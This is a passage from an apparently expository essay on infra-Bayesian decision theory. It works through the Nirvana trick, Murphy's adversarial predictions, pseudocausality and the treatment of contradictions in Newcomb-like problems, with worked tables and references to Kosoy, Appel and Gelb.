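| Refuse | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the agent's policy is to pay and Murphy sets the prediction to "refuse", the branch with the letter disappears. That branch has a mass of only 0.01, but the house has no termites in the rest of that state, so the total is 1 and Murphy prefers the state where the prediction matches the policy.

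If the agent's policy is to refuse and Murphy writes in "pay", the branch with the letter again disappears, this time with a mass of 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is a house with termites. The total is 0.99, the same as in the matching state, because a contradiction is worth exactly as much as a house without termites. Murphy gains nothing from the wrong prediction, and the score is still correct. With infinite Nirvana there would be no tie, since any chance of a contradiction would make the wrong prediction infinitely good for the agent.

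Refusing scores higher, at 0.99 against 0.98901 for paying. The margin is small because the $1,000 payment is small compared with the termite damage. Causal decision theory also recommends refusing, because paying cannot remove termites. Evidential decision theory recommends paying. Once the letter has arrived, an owner who pays can be certain that the house has no termites, and an owner who refuses can be certain that it does, so the theory compares losing $1,000 by paying with losing $1 million by refusing.

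### Counterfactual mugging

In Gelb's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega still asks for $100 on heads, but on tails it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and one of refusing is worth nothing. To scale the amounts from 0 to 1, we add $100 to each and divide by $10,100. Losing $100 then has utility 0, gaining $10,000 has utility 1, and breaking even has utility 100/10,100, or about 0.0099.

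| Written policy | Coin | Probability | Utility if the agent would pay | Utility if the agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Heads | 0.5 | 0 | ⊥, counts as 1 |
| Pay | Tails | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | Heads | 0.5 | ⊥, counts as 1 | 0.0099 |
| Refuse | Tails | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

On tails, what the agent receives depends only on the written policy. On heads, it depends on the agent's action, and an action that departs from the written policy leads to ⊥.

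| Agent's policy | "Pay" written in | "Refuse" written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Murphy could deny a paying agent its $10,000 by writing in "refuse" as the prediction. But the agent would then contradict the prediction whenever the coin landed heads, and the missing mass of 0.5 would raise its score by more than the lost payment lowered it, so Murphy writes in "pay". If the agent refuses, writing in "pay" would give it the $10,000 and also make it contradict the prediction on heads, so Murphy writes in "refuse" and the agent scores 0.0099. The agent's best policy is therefore to pay.

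Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads. An infra-Bayesian agent still pays because of its update rule. After heads, each written policy keeps a mass of 0.5, and the constant b records what the agent would have got on tails.

| Written policy | Constant from tails | Pay now | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 |
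| Refuse | 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.005 = 0.0099 |

Paying has a worst case of 0.5 and refusing has a worst case of 0.0099, as before the flip. If the agent instead conditioned each written policy on heads separately and dropped the constants, paying would be worth 0 under one written policy and 1 under the other. Its worst case would then be 0, below the 0.0099 for refusing, so the agent would keep its $100.

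The update rule makes a similar difference in XOR blackmail. With the constants, paying after the letter arrives still scores 0.98901 and refusing scores 0.99. If the agent conditioned separately on the letter, paying would score at least 0.999 and refusing could score 0, so it would pay the blackmailer. In both problems, combining the Nirvana trick with separate conditioning leads to the choice that evidential decision theory recommends. The trick is enough for the answer in Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing before it chooses, but the other two answers also require the infra-Bayesian update.

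| Problem | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Infra-Bayesian theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

In each row, the infra-Bayesian answer is the policy with the highest V(π). Gelb describes the theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory and evaluates an agent's decision procedure by everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. She considers it an advantage that the infra-Bayesian version is defined precisely enough to run as code in an agent that learns from its environment.

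### How good a contradiction has to be

In counterfactual mugging, Murphy preferred the correct prediction by 0.5 to 0.505. With infinite Nirvana, the size of the margin would not matter. When a contradiction counts as 1, Murphy compares two quantities. Let p be the probability that the agent's behavior exposes the wrong prediction, and let v be the agent's average utility when it does not. Murphy has no reason to write in the wrong policy as long as:

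V(π) ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × v

This condition fails if a wrong prediction hurts the agent a lot and the agent seldom has a chance to expose it. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads with probability 0.3. With a correct prediction, a paying agent gets an expected 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If Murphy sets the prediction to "refuse", the agent contradicts him with probability only 0.3, so its value is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0099, or about 0.307. Murphy therefore chooses the wrong prediction, and paying scores about 0.307 instead of 0.7.

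Paying still scores higher than refusing, which scores 0.0099. But suppose the agent can also decline to play before the flip and get a guaranteed utility of 0.4. In a single round, it would decline, even though paying is worth 0.7. With infinite Nirvana, paying would score 0.7, so the agent would play.

Playing many rounds helps, because each round gives the agent another chance to expose a wrong prediction. If Murphy wrote in "refuse" for ten rounds, a paying agent would avoid a contradiction only if all ten flips landed tails. The surviving mass would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and the agent's value would be above 0.97. Murphy would do better to predict correctly throughout, which keeps the agent's value at 0.7. He may still gain by mispredicting in an occasional round, but the effect on the average shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

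Gelb proves a general result of this kind. As the discount factor approaches 1, the best score in the model converges to the highest V(π), and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the original problem. The theorem requires a condition called pseudocausality, which roughly means that a harmful misprediction must have some chance of being exposed. All three problems above satisfy this condition, but versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can violate it.

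Kosoy and Appel compared the two values for Nirvana in 2020. Their finite version gives the agent a reward of 1 at every step after the contradiction. They warned that this may not be enough to deter Murphy if the predicted situation is very unlikely or far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, rewards from step 500 onward make up only about 0.7% of the total weight. A contradiction at step 500 can add at most that much to the agent's value, so Murphy could accept it if the misprediction lowered the agent's value by 1% at the start.

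They used infinite reward in that post because it covers more decision problems, but they considered the finite version cleaner and closer to learning theory, where agents face a problem repeatedly and are judged by their long-run results. Gelb's examples use the finite version for repeated problems. Getting the right answer in a single round with a rare test would require infinite reward, but the agent then could not rank options with different chances of a contradiction.

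### From a trick to a consequence of the mathematics

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* shows that Nirvana, the infinite reward an agent would get for proving a predictor wrong, is optional. This partly answers the worry that Nirvana looks like an arbitrary addition to the agent's utility function. The agent never collects the reward, which serves only to influence an imaginary adversary.

Murphy never selects an option with any chance of infinite reward, so deleting all such options leaves every score unchanged. The remaining options form a belief function, which gives the possible distributions over histories for each policy. In counterfactual mugging, it maps paying to an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, and it maps refusing to a certain $0. This belief function no longer corresponds to a set of ordinary environments, because the payment on tails depends on the agent's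 policy.

The translation also works in the other direction. If one adds Nirvana as the next observation wherever a policy leaves the histories that a distribution covers, the result again corresponds to a set of ordinary environments. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis in this way and then deleting it recovers the original hypothesis. They leave it to philosophical taste whether to work with belief functions, which avoid Nirvana, or to keep Nirvana so that every hypothesis is a set of environments.

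The sign of the reward also depends on how the agent judges policies. An agent that judged each policy by its best case would need contradictions to be infinitely bad. In Newcomb's problem, its best case would then be $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so it would also take one box, as Kosoy confirmed to a reader who asked. If contradictions were infinitely bad but the agent judged policies by their worst case, Murphy would always mispredict, every policy would score minus infinity, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

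Appel later wrote that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible". Gelb's model suggests what he meant. Omega is never wrong, so no next state is possible after an action that Omega did not foresee, and the set of possible next-state distributions is empty. ⊥ takes the place of this set, with its usual value of 1, so the model doesn't need to add a reward to the agent's utility function.

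This derivation explains the value of a contradiction, but it doesn't determine what counts as one. The kernel returns ⊥ after a mismatch because the modeler decided that Omega cannot be wrong. If Omega were an ordinary forecaster with a good record, an action it had not foreseen would lead to a real state with a payoff, and the model would have to include that state.

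## Where the representation of predictors fails

In every problem so far, an agent whose policy Murphy mispredicted had some chance to act against the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent may have no such chance. It sees what Omega has put in the boxes before it chooses, and a wrong prediction can put it in a situation where it does what Omega expected.

### Two transparent boxes

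Box A always holds $1,000, and Box B holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can respond differently to an empty and a full Box B, so it has four deterministic policies. We name each policy by its response to an empty Box B, then its response to a full one, so "one/both" means taking only Box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full.

In one version of the problem, Omega leaves Box B empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes after seeing that Box B is empty. Let $1,000 have utility 0 and $1,001,000 have utility 1, so $1 million has utility 0.999. Each column below shows a policy that Murphy can write in and the resulting state of Box B.

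| Agent's policy | One/one (full) | One/both (full) | Both/one (empty) | Both/both (empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | 0.999 | ⊥, 1 | ⊥, 1 | ⊥, 1 | 0.999 |
| One/both | ⊥, 1 | 1 | ⊥, 1 | ⊥, 1 | 1 |
| Both/one | 0.999 | ⊥, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both/both | ⊥, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each policy's worst case equals V(π), its expected utility when Omega predicts it correctly, so the model recommends one/both, the best policy. An agent with this policy never sees an empty box, because it would leave $1,000 behind if it did. To show it an empty box, Murphy would have to write in a policy that takes both boxes, which the agent would immediately contradict.

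In the other version, Omega fills Box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only Box B after seeing that it is full. Now $1 million has utility 1, $1,000 has utility 0.001, and $0 has utility 0.

| Agent's policy | One/one (full) | One/both (empty) | Both/one (full) | Both/both (empty) | Worst case | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⊥, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One/both | ⊥, 1 | 0 | ⊥, 1 | ⊥, 1 | 0 | 0 |
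| Both/one | 1 | ⊥, 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Both/both | ⊥, 1 | ⊥, 1 | ⊥, 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The model fails here because it undervalues policies that would earn the million from a real Omega. Suppose the agent's policy is both/one, meaning that it takes both boxes if Box B is empty and one if Box B is full. Murphy sets the predicted policy to both/both, which leaves Box B empty, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, which the agent never sees. Both/one therefore ties with both/both, and one/one, which would also earn the million, scores lower than either.

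A larger reward for contradictions would not help, because the cells that set these scores have no missing mass. More rounds would not help either, because Murphy can show the agent an empty box every time. Gelb observes that an agent that learns this model learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a perfect predictor causes difficulty when the agent has to give something up in a good situation for that situation to occur at all, as when it refuses the $1,000 beside a full box. There is no difficulty if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it, as when it refuses the $1,000 beside an empty box.

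### Pseudocausality

Gelb's condition makes this distinction exact. Let C(π) be the set of histories in which every action is the one that π would take, whatever the observations are. A Newcombian problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π:

if every history that can occur under π lies in C(π*), then π is optimal too

"Can occur under π" means that the history has positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor predicts π. If a bad policy π breaks the condition, Murphy can make π the predictor's prediction, and an agent following π* will never take an action that departs from π.

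In the version that depends on the empty box, the only optimal policy is one/both. The other three policies lead either to taking one box when Box B is full or to taking both when it is empty. One/both leads to neither outcome, so the condition holds.

The version that depends on the full box has two optimal policies, one/one and both/one, and each fails. Under one/both, Box B is empty and the agent takes only Box B, which one/one would also do on seeing an empty box. Under both/both, Box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as both/one would also do. Yet neither one/both nor both/both is optimal.

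The condition does not depend on how likely a revealing history is. Counterfactual mugging satisfies it because a refusing agent keeps its money on heads, which a paying agent would not do. It would still satisfy the condition if the coin landed heads once in a million flips, although Murphy could then mispredict almost freely in a single round.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a similar problem. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it pays on arrival. The driver predicts perfectly whether the agent will pay and leaves it behind if it won't. Death has utility 0, survival after paying 0.4, and survival without paying 0.5.

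| Agent's policy | "Pay" written in | "Refuse" written in | Worst case | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Refuse | ⊥, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only history that can occur under refusing is death in the desert. That history is also compatible with a policy of paying, because the agent makes no choice in it. Since refusing is not optimal, the problem is not pseudocausal. Murphy leaves the agent in the desert under either policy, so the agent has no reason to pay in this model.

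Even after the agent arrives in the city, Murphy can still select the environment with "refuse" written in. A reader who worked through this example expected the arrival to turn that environment into a contradiction, but Appel replied that the ordinary update applies. The update leaves the environment with no mass on the observed branch and a constant of 0, the utility of dying in the desert. Paying and refusing are therefore both worth 0 under it.

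The failure comes from translating the agent's belief function into a set of environments that respond only to actions, not from maximin. If a maximin agent directly uses a belief function that maps paying to survival at a price and refusing to death, the worst-case utilities are 0.4 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

### Why repetition corrects harmful predictions

Gelb's theorem requires pseudocausality to show that the model yields the right policy in the long run. Let γ be the discount factor per round and V* the highest V(π) in a single round. The proof shows that the best score in the model approaches V* as γ approaches 1, and that any policy whose score is close to V* earns close to V* in the original problem.

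The claim about earnings follows at once, because no policy scores more in the model than it earns in the original problem.

Showing that such a score is attainable takes more work. Let the agent follow π* in every round, and suppose that in some round Murphy's choice causes no loss of mass. Then every history that can occur under the policy he wrote in is compatible with π*. By pseudocausality that policy is optimal, and the agent gets V* in the round. So any choice that gives the agent less than V* destroys some mass. Murphy has only finitely many choices worth considering in a round, so the largest mass that survives a harmful one, which we call α, is below 1.

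After m harmful rounds, at most αᵐ of the mass is left. A round's weight in the discounted total is at most 1 − γ, and only surviving mass can lower the score. The damage from all harmful rounds together is therefore at most:

(1 − γ) × (α + α² + α³ + …) = (1 − γ) × α / (1 − α)

Gelb's own bound compares αᵐ with the discounted weight of m rounds, but it rests on the same two facts. In counterfactual mugging with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, writing in "refuse" leaves a mass of 0.7, so α is 0.7 and the damage is at most about 2.33 × (1 − γ). This bound is 0.23 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.0023 at 0.999. In the full-box problem, a harmful prediction leaves all the mass in place, so α would be 1 and the sum would grow without bound.

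### A predictor that sometimes errs

A small chance of error restores pseudocausality. Suppose that in the full-box version Omega also fills Box B with probability ε when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing Box B full. Then even if Murphy has written in both/both, an agent with the policy both/one may see a full box and contradict him by taking only that box.

Let ε be 0.1, and let utility run from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1,001,000, so $1 million is worth 0.999 and $1,000 is worth 0.001. Against a real Omega, both/one earns 0.999 a round and both/both earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009.

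In a single round of the model, the both/both and both/one policies each score 0.1009. Murphy sets the prediction to both/both against either policy. With probability 0.1, the agent finds a full box. A both/both agent then leaves with $1,001,000, while a both/one agent contradicts the prediction, which counts the same as winning $1,001,000.

With more rounds, the tie breaks. Murphy can mispredict a both/one agent in m of n rounds, but this leaves only 0.9ᵐ of the mass. The table gives the agent's average utility per round, without discounting, when Murphy picks the m that is worst for the agent.

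| Rounds | Rounds mispredicted | Score of both/one | Score of both/both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.191 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.652 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.965 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.101 |

Murphy does best to predict correctly throughout if there are about 9,000 rounds or more. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is about 99,000 rounds. The theorem holds for any positive ε, but it does not specify how long the agent has to wait.

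If contradictions have infinite value, one round is enough for any positive ε. Appel compared the two conventions for a hitchhiker whose driver is right 99% of the time. Let N be the value of a contradiction.

| Agent's policy | "Pay" written in | "Refuse" written in | Worst case, N = 1 | Worst case, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.010 | 0.396 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

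When N is 1, the agent pays, but for a poor reason. The 0.010 comes entirely from the small chance of proving the driver wrong, not from being rescued. Appel called the two numbers "suspiciously close" and warned that small changes to the setup would produce wrong decisions. For example, if the agent could get a guaranteed 0.1 by staying out of the desert, it would stay out, even though an agent that goes and pays can expect 0.396.

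### Agents that flip private coins

The restriction to deterministic policies is essential when a contradiction has infinite value. In the original Newcomb's problem, with $1 million at utility 1 and $1,000 at utility 0, suppose an agent uses a private coin to take one box with probability p. Murphy can write either deterministic policy into the environment.

| Written policy | Contradiction worth infinity | Contradiction worth 1 |
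|---|---|---|
| One box | p × 1 + (1 − p) × ∞ = ∞ | p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 |
| Both boxes | p × ∞ + (1 − p) × 0 = ∞ | p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p |
| Worst case | ∞ | p |

The agent gets infinite utility whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so it would rather take one box with probability 0.001 than take one box for certain.

In the bounded version, the agent scores p, so its best choice is to take one box with certainty. This score is reasonable because an Omega that could foresee how the coin lands would give the agent $1 million with probability p and $1,000 otherwise, for an expected utility of p.

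This good behavior depends on $1 million having the maximum utility and on there being only one round. If $1 million has utility 0.9 and the agent takes one box with probability p, the two written policies give it 1 − 0.1p and p. Taking one box for certain then scores 0.9, but taking it with probability 10/11 scores about 0.909. Repetition makes the problem worse because each flip is another chance to contradict the policy Murphy has written. Even if $1 million has utility 1, an agent that takes one box with probability 0.1 scores 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995, over 50 rounds. If Omega foresaw every flip, the agent would average 0.1. The bounded version therefore also needs the restriction to deterministic policies, at least for repeated problems.

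A coin that is part of the environment does not cause this trouble. In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and waits there. The agent scores 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies. Going to either city for certain scores 0, because Murphy fills in that city as Death's prediction. Now suppose the agent can pay 0.01 for a coin whose result Death cannot foresee, and let the coin pick the city. "Buy the coin and obey it" is a deterministic policy, so Murphy can fill it in like any other. The agent survives half the time under this policy and scores 0.49 after paying for the coin, so it buys the coin.

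### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* sorts hypotheses into classes by how the possible histories depend on the agent's policy. Each hypothesis is a belief function, which assigns a set of distributions to each policy.

- **Causal** hypotheses correspond to sets of environments. Any distribution in the set for one policy must come from an environment whose results under all the other policies are in their sets too. These hypotheses may include Nirvana.
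- **Pseudocausal** hypotheses contain no Nirvana. If a distribution is in the set for π, and another policy π′ could have produced every history to which it gives any probability, then it must also be in the set for π′.
- **Acausal** hypotheses contain no Nirvana and need not meet any such condition.

Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail, Death in Damascus and transparent Newcomb with a fallible Omega are all pseudocausal. The full-box version of transparent Newcomb is acausal when Omega is perfect. The set for the policy of always taking both boxes contains the history in which Box B is empty and the agent takes both. An agent that takes both boxes when Box B is empty, but only Box B when it is full, could have produced the same history. The pseudocausal condition would therefore add that history to the second policy's set, where it would become the worst case.

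This condition is stricter than Gelb's because it applies to every pair of policies, while hers concerns only an optimal one. The empty-box version shows the difference. Under one/one, the box is full and the agent takes one box. Both/one could have produced the same history, but Omega never gives a both/one agent a full box, so the problem is acausal by the 2020 definition. The model still solves it, because adding a good history to the set for a bad policy does not change the worst case.

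Appel later described the classes by what a hidden state has to contain. For a causal hypothesis, a state is an environment, which specifies a response to anything the agent might do. For a pseudocausal hypothesis, it is a destiny, a complete history that the agent will either follow or contradict. For an acausal hypothesis, it is a destiny together with the policy that produced it. The full-box problem depends on what the agent would do with a full box, and the destiny "empty box, take both, $1,000" leaves that out.

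### Infinite reward at a vanishing probability

Kosoy and Appel looked for ways to fit acausal problems into sets of environments anyway. One was to make the agent explore by having a coin occasionally reverse its intended action. Omega knows how the coin landed and, when the action is reversed, reverses its own decision about the box too. Murphy may predict that the agent intends to take both boxes in every case. On an exploring round, Omega then fills Box B, and the agent's true intention to take one box is revealed. The method works, but it changes the problem by requiring an Omega that predicts intentions and reverses its decision whenever the coin reverses the action.

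Their other approach starts from the fallible predictor. Suppose Omega errs with some unknown probability ε of at most 0.01, and contradictions have infinite value. If Murphy writes in both/both against a both/one agent, the agent's value is infinite for every positive ε, but at ε = 0 it is only the value of the $1,000. The set of hypotheses has to be closed, so it includes the limit ε = 0, and Murphy chooses it.

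*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* blocks the limit by replacing measures with surmeasures. A surmeasure is an ordinary measure plus a label, "possible" or "impossible", on every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled "possible", but one with probability zero may be too. A zero-probability history labelled "possible" is written as having probability 0⁺, and it still makes the total value infinite. The post also changes the definition of distance, so that a surmeasure that labels a given Nirvana history "possible" can't come arbitrarily close to one that labels it "impossible". The limit of the fallible predictors now keeps its "possible" label, so Murphy avoids it.

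In the full-box problem, a wrong prediction now has infinite value if the agent could have exposed it by seeing the box in its other state. Murphy therefore has to use the agent's own policy as the prediction, so the four scores become 1, 0, 1 and 0.001, the same as V(π). The hitchhiker who would pay scores 0.4.

The post shows that acausal hypotheses can also be put into this form and recovered by deleting Nirvana. It also proves that the acausal class is broad enough for the original purpose. Given a single environment that depends on the agent's policy, maximin picks the same policies as updateless decision theory, as long as policy changes in the very distant future have little effect on the present.

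This approach required a good deal of extra machinery. Infinite reward on a branch that an observation rules out would make the constant b infinite, so the update must first discard every member of the set that has Nirvana on such a branch. Combining causal hypotheses into a prior requires deleting Nirvana, mixing the hypotheses, and then restoring Nirvana. Surmeasures also require the labels and the new distance. Appel later called the post "somewhat embarrassing".

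The agent's choice also depends on the difference between a probability of 0⁺ and a probability of 0, which no amount of observation can detect and better notation cannot remove. The 2020 post concedes that its solutions assume an agent that already has the right hypothesis, and that whether an agent could learn it is the more interesting question. Kosoy has since argued that the failure may be unavoidable for learning agents, because they have to discard a hypothesis once they see something it rules out. An agent that has come to expect an empty box and then finds a full one would discard the hypothesis that linked the box to its policy. She suspects that there is "a literal impossibility theorem lurking there", though nobody has stated one. She added that an agent using infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory whose hypotheses also cover the results of computations, would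 take one box in a simple repeated form of the full-box problem but would still go wrong in more complicated cases.

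## Whether the empty set explains impossibility

Giving a wrong prediction the highest possible value keeps Murphy from choosing it. This can lead to the right policy, but by itself it does little to explain why the wrong prediction is impossible. In her 2021 AXRP interview with Filan, Kosoy said that she had introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc idea and that the empty set later explained it. Filan thought that the infinite reward seemed like a hack and that the empty set expressed impossibility more naturally.

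### The worst model of a theory

Kosoy supports the rule partly with an informal analogy to logic. In logic, a theory is a collection of statements, and a model of the theory is a situation in which all of them are true. A statement follows from the theory exactly when it is true in every model. Someone who knows that a theory is true, but not which model is actual, can therefore prove only the gains available in the worst model. Maximin treats a hypothesis like a theory and its environments like models, so a policy's lower expectation is the highest utility that one can prove the policy has.

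A theory that contradicts itself has no models, and every statement follows from it. If "the agent takes both boxes and Omega foresaw one" contradicts the rest of the theory, adding it lets us prove that the agent gets a billion dollars, or any larger sum. An empty set of environments guarantees every utility for the same reason. On this reading, the value is infinite because a contradictory hypothesis puts no limit on what one can prove, not because contradictions are good.

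The analogy also explains why ignorance and contradiction are at opposite ends of the scale. A hypothesis that allows anything has the most models and proves the least, while a contradictory one has no models and proves everything.

Kosoy told AXRP that she sees infra-Bayesianism as, in some sense, a synthesis of probability theory and logic. Intersecting two credal sets acts as "and", and taking the convex hull of their union acts as "or". Ordinary logic is a special case, because any set of outcomes corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that are certain to produce one of those outcomes. Other credal sets can violate the distributive law of classical logic. One example is the claim, about a single coin flip, that "the coin is fair, and it either always lands heads or always lands tails". The convex hull of the last two possibilities includes every chance of heads from 0 to 1,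 so combining it with "the coin is fair" leaves a fair coin. Classical logic lets us rewrite the claim as "the coin is fair and always lands heads, or the coin is fair and always lands tails". Both halves of this version are empty, so their combination is empty too. A bet on heads is therefore worth 0.5 in the first form and infinity in the second.

So whether a hypothesis counts as contradictory can depend on the order in which one combines its parts. "And" can also be discontinuous when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose one claim puts a rod's length at exactly 1 meter and another at exactly 1 meter plus a tiny amount. Together they yield ⊥ however tiny the amount is, but if it is zero, the two claims agree. Kosoy noted this kind of discontinuity in her outline of the logic. The post *infra bayesian logic* tried several ways to repair such faults, but none worked. The analogy is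 a good guide to why the empty set has the highest value, but nobody has yet turned it into a full theory of reasoning.

In one respect the theory improves on classical logic, where a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Gelb interprets a hypothesis's missing probability mass as the probability of a logical contradiction, and a hypothesis missing only some of its mass still provides useful information about the rest.

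### If the impossible had happened

Philosophers have long disagreed about conditionals whose first half is impossible. On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds where A holds that are most like ours. If A holds in no possible world, the conditional is true whatever B is, and philosophers call it vacuously true. "If seven were even, it would be divisible by two" and "if seven were even, it would be raining in Lima" are then both true.

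Many people find the second conditional plainly false. A rival view accounts for this judgment by adding impossible worlds in which seven is even, some of which resemble ours more than others. It rains in Lima in some of these worlds, but there is no reason to think it rains in the ones most like ours.

The infra-Bayesian treatment of a wrong prediction is close to Lewis's. It makes the statement "if the agent took both boxes when Omega had foreseen one, it would get at least u" true for every number u. Someone who believes in impossible worlds would probably object that the agent would get $1,001,000, since Omega would have filled the opaque box. But if we put that figure into the model, and $0 for the opposite mistake, the agent faces ordinary Knightian uncertainty about the boxes and takes both. The vacuous reading is more useful here, because the natural answer to "what would happen if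 Omega were wrong?" leads the agent to choose badly.

The empty set is much less useful for comparing the agent's own options. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals about logical impossibilities. If the agent is a deterministic program, only one of its options is consistent with its source code. To compare that option with the others, the agent has to consider what would happen if the program produced an output that it doesn't produce. Vacuous truth doesn't help, because it gives every impossible output the same value.

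Kosoy and Appel avoid the difficulty by leaving the agent's policy open. Their hypothesis contains a possible world for taking one box and another for taking both, even though a complete description of the agent would rule out one of them. Only the combinations in which the prediction and the action differ are impossible. The agent chooses between policies using only values from possible worlds, and the empty set removes the rest. The empty set therefore explains what the agent can ignore, but not what would follow from an option it will not take.

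### Worst case or best case

Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that it had to use worst-case reasoning. He suggested that best-case reasoning would give the same results if contradictions were worth minus infinity. Kosoy confirmed this for Newcomb's problem, where an imagined helper who picks the best environment also avoids a wrong prediction. If the sign of the empty set's infinite utility depends on whether an adversary or a helper picks the environment, that utility seems to have little to do with impossibility.

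The two conventions agree on several problems, but not on all of those in the previous sections. The table shows which policy scores highest under each convention in a single round. The name of each transparent-box policy again gives the response to an empty Box B first, then the response to a full one.

| Problem | Worst case, contradiction worth ∞ | Best case, contradiction worth −∞ |
|---|---|---|
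| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, depends on empty box | One/both | Tie between one/both and both/both |
| Transparent boxes, depends on full box | Tie between both/one and both/both | Tie between one/one and both/one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Tie between paying and refusing | Pay |

In the first three problems, a wrong prediction always has some chance of being exposed, so both conventions eliminate it. In the last three, some wrong predictions have no chance of being exposed, so the choice of convention matters. The optimistic agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because the best environment consistent with its policy is the one where the driver predicts that it will pay. It also does well when the contents of Box B depend on how it would respond to a full box, since both of its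 tied policies earn the million.

Optimism's weakness shows up in the version that depends on the empty box. A real Omega would give a both/both agent only $1,000. But the helper can write in "one/both" and show the agent a full box. The agent then takes both boxes, as a one/both agent would, so the mistake never comes to light and the bad policy scores as well as the good one. Optimism therefore overrates bad policies that look like good ones in a good situation. This is the reverse of pessimism's error, which is to underrate good policies that look like bad ones in a bad situation.

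Kosoy replied to Shah that only worst-case reasoning gives a learning agent guarantees about its long-run utility. The best case gives only an upper bound. If the chance of red is between 0.2 and 0.6, the optimistic agent values a bet on black at 0.8 and takes it, but the bet may be worth only 0.4, less than the 0.45 for declining. So an agent that is optimistic about predictors is also optimistic about everything else it cannot describe.

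I take her reply to settle which convention a learning agent should prefer, but not what the infinite value means. A discussion under the post *Kosoy’s infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)* shows the difficulty. The post treats the extra elements in the theory as ways a game can end, with a reward for either the agent or its adversary. A commenter objected that ⊥ represents a contradiction among assumptions or observations, which is not at all like winning or losing. The answer was that the Nirvana trick makes the two readings equivalent, and the commenter agreed that they have the same algebra.

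Missing mass illustrates the equivalence. A measure with total mass 0.9 corresponds to an ordinary distribution that gives probability 0.1 to one extra outcome. If that outcome has utility 1, every calculation comes out the same whether we call it "contradiction" or "paradise". The readings differ only in what the agent expects to see. It could arrive in paradise and learn that the hypothesis was right, but it can never observe a contradiction. As Kosoy told AXRP, this is why assuming an infinite reward for a wrong prediction is consistent with everything the agent will experience, given a predictor that is never wrong. But the mathematics specifies only that Murphy will not choose a certain option. It has no separate notion of impossibility, so the modeler has to supply the reason.

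### Actions the agent believes it cannot take

Murphy avoids an empty set, but the agent seeks one out. The urn agent did this when it chose the fourth action, which its hypothesis made impossible. Older research on decision theory includes agents deliberately designed to behave this way, although the behavior looks absurd.

These agents choose by searching for proofs. The agent is a program A, the world is a program U that contains A, and the agent can inspect both. For each action a, the agent looks for a proof that "if A outputs a, then U outputs u" for some utility u, and it takes the action with the highest u. Suppose it can take $5 or $10. It may find a proof that taking $10 yields nothing, and so take the $5. The proven statement is then vacuously true because the agent never took the $10, so the agent gets $5 less than it could have without making any logical error.

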